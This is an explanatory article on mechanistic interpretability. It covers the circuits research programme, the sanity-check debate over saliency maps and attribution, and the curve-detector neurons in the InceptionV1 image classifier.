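# Reverse engineering neural networks: the circuits research programme and how it differs from probing and attribution

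## What it means to reverse engineer a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by the computation its internal parts carry out. The circuits programme, which gave the field its name, examines the numbers inside a trained network to try to recover the algorithm they implement. Researchers at OpenAI set out the programme for image-recognition models in March 2020, and a team at Anthropic extended it to language models in December 2021. Researchers still disagree about how far it has succeeded, partly because they disagree about what would count as an explanation.

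### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network uses layers of arithmetic to turn input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an answer, such as a score for each kind of object the network can recognise. Each layer is made up of units called neurons, and the value a neuron takes on a particular input is its activation. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. Training fixes the weights, so they stay the same from one photograph to the next while the activations change. Activity in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

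The arithmetic of a single neuron fits on one line. Much of the early circuits work concerned InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each of its neurons adds up the activations of neurons in the previous layer, multiplied by their weights, and then applies a function called ReLU, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In*. ReLU leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. Take an invented neuron with three inputs: a wheel detector, a window detector and a fur detector. Its weights are 1.5, 1.0 and −2.0, and it also adds a constant of −0.5. On a photograph of a street the three detectors have activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, so the neuron computes

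1.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.6 − 2.0 × 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.1

and its activation is 1.1. On a photograph of a dog the detectors stand at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The total comes to −1.95, and ReLU turns that into 0. This neuron is a crude car detector.

The formula looks like an explanation only because its inputs were given names. The inputs in a real network have no names, and without them the formula is just "1.5 times one number, plus another number, minus twice a third, minus a half", which explains nothing. The sums are easy, but a network contains an enormous number of them, all unlabelled.

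The code that produced the network doesn't explain what its parts detect. That code fixes the number of layers and the pattern of connections, then repeatedly shows the network an example, measures the error in its answer, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It contains no instructions for detecting wheels or fur, and the same code run on chest X-rays would produce quite different detectors. Chris Olah, the researcher most closely associated with the circuits programme, said in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that people cannot write a program that classifies images but can write a neural network that creates one. The program it creates consists of the network's weights, which no person wrote.

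Anyone who holds a neural network can inspect every weight, so the usual phrase "black box" is slightly misleading. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares this with neuroscience, where researchers go to great lengths to map which neurons in a brain connect to which. Even that map would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. People who study artificial networks already have all of this information, but they lack a way to interpret it.

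### A compiled program with no source code

A programmer writes source code, with named variables and comments, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a long series of machine instructions without most of those names. Reverse engineers work backwards from the binary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), much as a programmer might turn complicated binaries into source code that people can read. Ten months earlier, Voss and colleagues had likened a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions.

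Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matched the two sides piece by piece:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs it | Architecture |
| Contents of memory during a run | Activations |
| A variable | A neuron, or a direction in a layer's activations |

He also used it to argue that nobody will understand a network by listing its responses, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input. Even a black-and-white image of ten pixels by ten has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. One alternative is to study the network's behaviour only near a single input. Reverse engineers of software instead read a program's code, which is finite and describes its behaviour on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite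 description, so if people can learn to read them, the size of the input space matters less.

Some of the working methods also carry over. Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* contains his notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Yona's colleagues distinguish static analysis, which examines a binary without running it, from dynamic analysis, which examines it as it runs. Circuits researchers similarly study both a network's weights and its activations on chosen inputs.

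In the same notes, Nanda records a big disanalogy between ordinary software and networks. Someone reverse engineering software mostly knows how the program stores its inputs, because images and text come in standard formats. In a network, most of the work is finding out what the internal quantities stand for. Olah calls this arguably the central task. His hope that it can be done rests on a likeness between neurons and bytes. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep one thing in each byte. Similarly, functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which often seems to encourage one meaning per neuron. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and the table's row "a variable = a neuron" fails for them.

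Yona also told Nanda that professionals rarely try to decompile a whole program, which Yona considers a massive waste of time. They look for the one function that matters to them, make educated guesses, and check details only where a guess requires it. This surprised Nanda, who had thought the goal was to recover all of the source code. Recovering readable source code for an entire neural network is therefore a stricter goal than software reverse engineers usually set themselves.

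A further difference, which seems to me more serious than either of these, is that every binary a compiler produced had readable source code.

Somebody wrote a program's original source code so that other people could follow it, and one of Yona's main techniques is to get into that programmer's mindset. A trained network has no such source code and no programmer whose mindset we could imagine. Some parts of the network may have a short, readable account of what they do, and others may not. We can learn which only from worked cases, not from the analogy with software.

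The size of large models is another reason for doubt. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and without the blocks that hold ordinary neurons, while GPT-3 had 96 layers. They wrote that full reverse engineering of large models remained a very long way off. In the 2021 interview, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (roughly, weights), compared with hundreds of billions in the largest language models.

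### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* opened the programme with three claims that it labelled speculative. It took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept his claims that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought strong claims were worth making even if one might turn out as wrong as Schwann's third. They meant their claims partly as hypotheses about networks and partly as advice on how to study them.

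The first claim in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. For example, if two neurons have activations of 1.1 and 0.4, and a direction weights them by 0.6 and 0.8, the feature's value on that input is 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.98. A single neuron is the special case with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. "Zoom In" mostly studies single neurons, but it keeps the more general definition because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated inputs, and another combination of neurons may be easier to interpret.

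The next claim is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. When the features are single neurons in adjacent layers, the connection between them is simply the weight. When they are directions n₁ and n₂, and W is the table of weights between the two layers, the connection has strength n₁Wn₂ᵀ. This is the sum of all the weights from neurons in the first direction to neurons in the second, each scaled by how much its two neurons contribute to their directions. The authors often studied circuits of fewer than a dozen features. They claimed that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits, and their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves.

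Later definitions are stricter. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the network as a graph G = (V, E) of neurons and weighted connections, and defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph C = (V_C, E_C) responsible for a given task. The 2020 definition does not require a circuit to be minimal, and it does not specify how much of a network's behaviour a circuit must account for to count as the explanation.

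The last claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The authors had the least evidence for this claim, and they called that evidence anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple visual features in several image models, and tests on other kinds of network came later. They thought the programme could survive if this claim failed, but not if either of the other two did. If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could make something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it from model to model. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few models of special importance and, as the authors put it, hope those stop changing every year.

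Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* helps explain why *Zoom In* presented claims in this state. Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which a community shares a paradigm, from periods in which it has none and researchers struggle to be productive. Tom McGrath of DeepMind had pointed out to Olah and colleagues that interpretability fitted the second description well. Its researchers did not agree on what they were studying, which methods to use or how to judge a result. Those with a background in deep learning wanted benchmarks, while those from human-computer interaction wanted trials with users. Olah and colleagues proposed to follow natural science and make small claims that an experiment could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. They acknowledged that such claims cover far less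 than the behaviour of a whole model.

They also appealed to the microscope, which languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through it made it a scientific instrument. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the work for being qualitative, but it is weak evidence that the work will succeed, since plenty of qualitative beginnings led nowhere. Four years later, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) still described the field as pre-paradigmatic and its notion of a feature as elusive. Olah had also had trouble defining a feature in 2022. Requiring a feature to be a property that people can name excludes anything a network represents that people have no concept for, while allowing any function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car". He preferred to describe features as the independent units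 into which a representation breaks down, and conceded that this was fuzzier.

### Where the programme and its name came from

The programme is older than Anthropic. According to the contributions note in *Zoom In*, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. At OpenAI he led the interpretability team, known as Clarity. Gabriel Goh extended his early results there, and Nick Cammarata then worked on larger circuits and studied curve detectors in detail. The team was at work well before it published. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a forum post from November 2019, already credits Clarity with shaping Olah's thinking, and he presented the ideas in a keynote talk that year. *Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online journal Olah had co-founded. It opened the Circuits thread, a series that ran until April 2021 and invited outside researchers to contribute.

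Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues. The first paper in Anthropic's new series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, was by Elhage and colleagues and came out on 22 December 2021. The series builds heavily on the Distill articles, according to its home page. Elhage and colleagues wrote that no comparable project yet existed for language models. Researchers in language processing had been examining the internals of such models since about 2016 and had reason to disagree.

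Olah also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", to distinguish his work from other interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace its first public use to the Circuits thread and reprint his recollections. At the time, the dominant method for explaining image models was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. Many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain, where he worked before OpenAI, deeply distrusted these maps. Shortly before he left Google, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider, and he used it for the specific goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms. Others have since used the term more broadly.

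Researchers use saliency maps, probes and circuits research to answer different questions about a network. Suppose the invented car neuron were an entire network and its three detector values the entire input. Input attribution methods, such as saliency maps, score how much each part of the input mattered. On the street photograph, wheels added 1.2 to the total, windows added 0.6 and fur subtracted 0.2. Probing tests what information is present inside the network. Researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to predict some property from the network's activations. A probe on the car neuron could probably predict whether the photographer was outdoors, since that is where most cars are, even though nothing in the neuron's arithmetic concerns the outdoors. Circuits researchers try to work out what computation the network performs: which quantities it combines, with what weights, and whether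 the same rule will still hold on other photographs.

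## Saliency maps, and the tests that many of them failed

By 2018 researchers had invented many ways to draw a saliency map, the kind of explanation Olah wanted to distinguish from his own work. They often chose between these methods by looking at the maps.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest map is a gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for one class on an image x, the map is

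E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A gradient-based saliency map shows, for each pixel, the rate at which the network's score for a class would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these maps to roughly locate objects before separating them from the background.

For the invented car neuron on the street photograph, the gradient consists of the weights 1.5, 1.0 and −2.0. Many researchers multiply the gradient by the input, which gives the contributions of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.2. On the dog photograph, the neuron's total is −1.95. ReLU is flat below zero, so every gradient is 0 and the map is blank, even though fur accounts for most of that total.

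Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. Their method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image. It fades gradually from the baseline to the real image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far the pixel moved:

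IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Their example is a network with one neuron, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at 2 is therefore 0, so a gradient map gives x a score of 0 even though x alone caused the output to change. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope along the path from 0 to 2 by the length of the path. The slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so x gets a score of 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in output. With many inputs, the scores still add up to the change in output from the baseline, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

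Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms because they distrusted the available experiments. One common experiment scrambles the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. But a scrambled image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Axioms also leave some choices open. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing and underlies the popular tool SHAP, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

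### Maps of a ruined network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They tested this on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

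In their cascading test, they replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then did the same to each layer below it in turn until every layer was random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. After each step they drew a new map for the same image and compared it with the original. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that looks as sensible for it as for a network trained on the true labels cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

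"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps using several measures. Spearman rank correlation, computed both with and without the signs of the scores, measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of their edges. Comparing a real map with random noise gave values close to zero on all of these measures.

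| Method | How it scores the image | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | As above | Outline of the object stays, signs scramble |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
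| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

In the starkest case, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton and for the same network with entirely random weights. With integrated gradients, the bird in a photograph was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the attribution values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

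A map can look right for a ruined network because it traces edges. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no trained model, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around that pixel are on. The same ones are on throughout a patch of even colour, so the map is flat there, but the pattern changes at an edge and so does the map. Multiplying by the input strengthens the effect because it adds the image's own features to the map. Since objects have outlines, a viewer who expects the network to rely on a bird in the image sees the bird highlighted and takes the map as confirmation.

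### What the defenders replied

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to a workshop version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In their reply (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), they attributed the similarity to how it had been measured. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients must give all of them a score of zero, whatever the network. Those shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers that share zeros in half their places already correlate at more than 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. When they kept the scores' signs, it dropped to zero.

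The later *Sanity Checks* paper reports the correlation both ways, so integrated gradients has a mixed result there. Sundararajan and Taly's reply answers the criticism of the scores, but only part of the criticism of the visualisations. They agreed that people look at the visualisation rather than the scores, and they did not claim to have shown that attribution methods are trustworthy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the failures on the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may too. They built tasks in which the correct maps for trained and random networks would have to differ. In one, each image put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps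 for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those for untrained networks covered both halves. Guided backpropagation passed this test as well as the plain gradient did.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a further objection, to the randomising itself, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They pointed out that if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above won't change that, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. They also proved that pure noise gets an almost perfect score when SSIM is the measure, which favours plain gradients because they look rather like noise. In their own tests, they covered parts of an image with blurred patches and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat both the gradient and integrated gradients, as did several versions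 of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network in shares.

These replies show that nobody should rank methods by how much their maps change, and that guided backpropagation does respond to training on some tasks. They do not account for the X-ray example, in which no trained layer remained. A person looking at a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle still cannot tell whether the map depends at all on what the network learned.

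Some jobs don't need that assurance. Cutting an object out of its background only requires a map that highlights the object. Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a recommendation, and a developer looking for bugs. Both would use the map as a hint about where to look, then check it. Even so, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues on chest X-rays, in which all seven methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists.

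### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what a user can infer from the scores alone. A person who was refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about what the model would do if one feature changed a little.

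The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as a black image nearly always does. For any chosen behaviour near the input, the class of possible models must also include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

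Under these assumptions, take any two behaviours near the input, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income", and any rule for telling them apart by the scores. The rule's specificity is how reliably it recognises the first behaviour, and its sensitivity how reliably it recognises the second, each taken over the worst model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

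A coin toss that ignores the model does equally well.

Three small functions show why: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from above, g(x) = x/2, and h(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1). All three equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. Yet a slight increase in x above 2 leaves f unchanged, raises g and lowers h, as their gradients at 2 (0, 1/2 and −1) show. The zero gradient that looked like a defect in Sundararajan's example correctly describes the effect of this small increase on f, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes.

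The result is about the worst case, and real training might never produce awkward models like h, so the paper also tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data such as credit applications, the gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better, but on images every method was near chance. The image experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people don't read saliency maps one pixel at a time.

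The theorem also applies only to methods that are both complete and linear, and it does not rule out querying the model directly. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

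### How researchers judge attribution now

Researchers still have no agreed test for saliency maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) lists what they measure on images: faithfulness (whether covering the highlighted parts changes the answer), localisation (whether the map falls on the object), robustness to tiny changes in the input, and how concentrated the map is. It argues that methods tested in different papers cannot be compared, because studies choose different baselines and thresholds. Localisation can also be misleading. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that tumours and brain lesions often stand out visually from the tissue around them, so a method that merely picks out conspicuous things will appear to explain the diagnosis.

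Researchers still use the randomisation test, now usually as one check among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods, calls it necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the test but omits the similarity measure SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. The choice of measure can determine the result. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps that a new method called SplitLRP produced before and after researchers randomised the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56.

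*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, shows how hard the results of these tests are to interpret. It tested SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, on 40 pictures from four apple classes. The rank correlation with the original map was 0.75 after the classifier at the top was randomised and 0.81 after the next block was randomised too. It fell to 0.32 once the middle blocks were randomised, and was 0.26 for a wholly random network. The study concluded that low-level image structure determines much of the map, but if image structure alone were responsible, the correlation should have stayed high. The figures fit Binder's account better, in which the map depends on learned weights, mostly those below the top.

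With language models, attribution methods score the words or word fragments (tokens) of the prompt, and most tests delete some of them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, blanks out the highest-scoring tokens to see whether the probability of the answer falls sharply, then keeps only those tokens to see whether it stays high. Such tests have two difficulties of their own. A method may do well only because its version of the test leaves more of the prompt intact, so *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes every method keep the same amount of the prompt on average. A model may also not need the deleted text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that models can write plausible text from memory after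 the relevant sentence is deleted.

The 2017 concern about unnatural test inputs also remains. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the model can handle normally. Gradients fail this standard because they describe only tiny changes, and deletion tests fail it unless the model was trained on prompts with gaps. The paper proposes training models differently, which does not help explain existing ones.

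### One function, two mechanisms

Even a saliency map that passed all these tests would not show how the network computes its output, which is what circuits researchers want to know. For integrated gradients, this follows from an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions, however they are built. The axiom is sensible for dividing credit among input features, but it prevents the method from distinguishing two mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

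The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) can also be computed as x − ReLU(x − 1), by a network in which the input also connects directly to the output. Both networks output x when x is below 1, and 1 when it is above. At x = 2, integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 in both. But in the first network the neuron is off at that input, so deleting it leaves the output at 1. In the second, the neuron has an activation of 1, and deleting it raises the output to 2. Anyone who had read the weights could predict both results. Circuits researchers later used gradients too, to score components inside a network instead of pixels, but their first detailed case relied on reading weights.

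## Curve detectors in an image classifier

The curve detectors are ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. A team at OpenAI expected to study them for a week but took months. Curves were a good test case because they are only a small step beyond edges, which nearly all researchers agreed the first layer of an image model learns to detect. Many doubted that later neurons track anything a person could name, and suspected that apparent ear or face detectors respond to texture instead. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace their connections back to the image.

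### Earlier work on what neurons detect

Much of the method comes from neuroscience. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded how single cells in the cat's visual cortex responded to patterns of light, and used the responses to sort the cells into simple and complex types. Neuroscientists often summarise such recordings in a tuning curve, a graph of a cell's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line.

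With an artificial network, researchers can also compute the image that excites a neuron most. Dumitru Erhan and co-authors proposed this in 2009 and called it activation maximisation. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus traced activations back to pixels in 2013, and their figures contain hints of curve detectors. DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google released in 2015, drew wide attention for the strange images it produced by strengthening whatever a network had detected in a photograph. In Network Dissection (2017), David Bau and co-authors scored each neuron by how well the regions where it fired overlapped with regions people had labelled with a concept.

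"Feature Visualization" (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, refined activation maximisation until people could often recognise something in the images. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) used those images to label neurons in displays of what a network had detected in a photograph. Activation Atlases (2019) arranged images of this kind into large maps that covered combinations of neurons as well as single ones.

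### How to compute a feature visualisation

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that excites one chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes:

1. Start with an image x made of random noise.
2. Run the network on it and record the neuron's activation, a(x).
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, ∂a/∂x.
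4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat until the activation is high enough.

The simplest saliency maps display the same kind of gradient for an unchanged photograph, while feature visualisation follows it to a new image.

On their own, these steps tend to produce speckled patterns that excite the neuron but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly at random during optimisation, which favours patterns that survive small movements. They can also optimise several images together and add a diversity term, which favours differences between them. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, the set should include both. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that researchers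 had tuned most of these refinements on a single network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

### The evidence from images

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image, and a single neuron can respond to a curve anywhere. The ten neurons are in an early layer called mixed3b. They respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four rely on images, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) covers those four in detail.

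The argument from dataset examples is correlational. Researchers collect the photographs on which a neuron fires and look for what they have in common. The neuron they studied most closely, 3b:379, fires in about 11% of cases. The photographs that activate it most strongly contain clear arcs at its preferred orientation. Weaker activations occur with flatter or slightly rotated arcs, and pre-ReLU activations near zero occur mostly with straight lines. The most negative pre-ReLU activations occur with curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

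Many of the images that activate the neuron most strongly are photographs of clocks, so they would also fit a clock detector. To test which it was, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight and visualised the result. This is attribution, but it avoids the disputes about saliency maps because it covers only one layer, where the neuron's total before ReLU is the sum of those products. The visualisations showed that the neuron was responding to the curves in the photographs.

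Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. His labels separated cleanly by activation, but strong activations are so rare that they barely show on a graph of all the neuron's activations. The team therefore weighted each image by how much it contributed to the neuron's average activation. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of that average. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Attribution revealed faint curves in many of the images Cammarata had labelled as something else. Still, the claim that the neuron has no second function depends on reinterpreting nearly half of its average activation after the images were labelled.

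The other three arguments from images are causal, because researchers change the image and observe the neuron's response. One is feature visualisation, which changes pixels only in ways that raise the neuron's activation. For these neurons it always produced arcs, even when the optimisation included a diversity term, which rewards varied images.

Synthetic images also suggest that these neurons detect curves. The team drew curves of varying orientation and curvature, and the best ones raised a neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles excited the neuron less than curves did, and the activation rose as the team rounded the corner off. However, the detection is not robust, because tiny changes in orientation or curvature, barely visible to a person, could shift the activation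 by several standard deviations.

For the joint tuning argument, the team rotated photographs that excited one of the ten neurons. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron with the next orientation rose. Unrelated detectors would be unlikely to show this pattern. The ten neurons do leave two large gaps in the circle of orientations, which neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill. Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to look for features spread across several neurons and found missing curve detectors.

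### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The remaining arguments are based on the network's weights. One is about how the network uses the curve detectors, which feed neurons in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect. Another is about how the network computes the detectors.

The layer before mixed3b, mixed3a, also has curve detectors. They are less precise, and each also responds weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which *Curve Detectors* calls an echo. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each mixed3a curve detector to each mixed3b one, with one weight for each position of the mixed3a detector within the mixed3b detector's field of view.

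For a later neuron that detects an arch (∩), the positive weights in the grid from the early arch detector also form an arch, surrounded by zeros or small negative weights. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small arcs that lie along the larger one, each roughly tangent to it. An early detector tilted slightly to the left tends to have its largest weights on the left side of the arch, where the larger curve tilts the same way. Early detectors for the opposite shape, a bowl (∪), have negative weights all along the arch.

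The negative weights keep a later arch detector from firing at bowls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three positions matter, and at each one the later neuron has a weight of +1 from the early arch detector and −1 from the early bowl detector. At each position, a bowl-shaped curve gives the early bowl detector an activation of 0.9 and the early arch detector an echo of 0.2. With the positive weights alone, the later neuron's total would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it would fire. The negative weights add 3 × −0.9 = −2.7, which brings the total to −2.1, and ReLU turns that into 0. The real detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, as this reading of the weights would lead us to expect.

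The arc of positive weights rotates with the curve that the detector prefers. If the preferred curve is turned by 45 degrees, the arc is too. Olah and colleagues call such a circuit equivariant. Someone who understands the circuit for one orientation largely understands it for the others, which saves a great deal of work.

InceptionV1 performs this step in two stages, first compressing the previous layer into fewer channels and then combining those across positions. The team multiplied the two sets of weights together to get a single grid, which simplifies the real computation by leaving out the ReLU between the stages.

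### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

The seventh argument came from building curve detectors without copying the trained weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the researchers set every weight by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found. Edge filters feed line detectors, line detectors feed early curve detectors, and both kinds of detector feed the final curve detectors. The original circuit has around 50,000 parameters and is probably the one Olah meant in his 2021 interview.

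The team tested both versions on drawn curves, and the handmade neurons' activations approximated the originals' across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade neurons were less robust to variations in colour and texture. *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda's list of open problems in the field, reports that inserting them into the network "(mostly)" recovered its original performance.

I find this the most convincing of the seven, because someone who had misread the weights would be unlikely to build a working detector. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, though the original neurons may also do other things. Ten neurons are a small part of InceptionV1, so the recovery of performance means little unless it is compared with the accuracy the network loses when they are removed.

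### Dog heads and blurred backgrounds

The curve circuit spans two layers. Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that spans four and ends in neurons that detect a dog's head whichever way it faces. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, each of which inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to either. The weights also encode position, so a neuron for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues had expected that a network might instead respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

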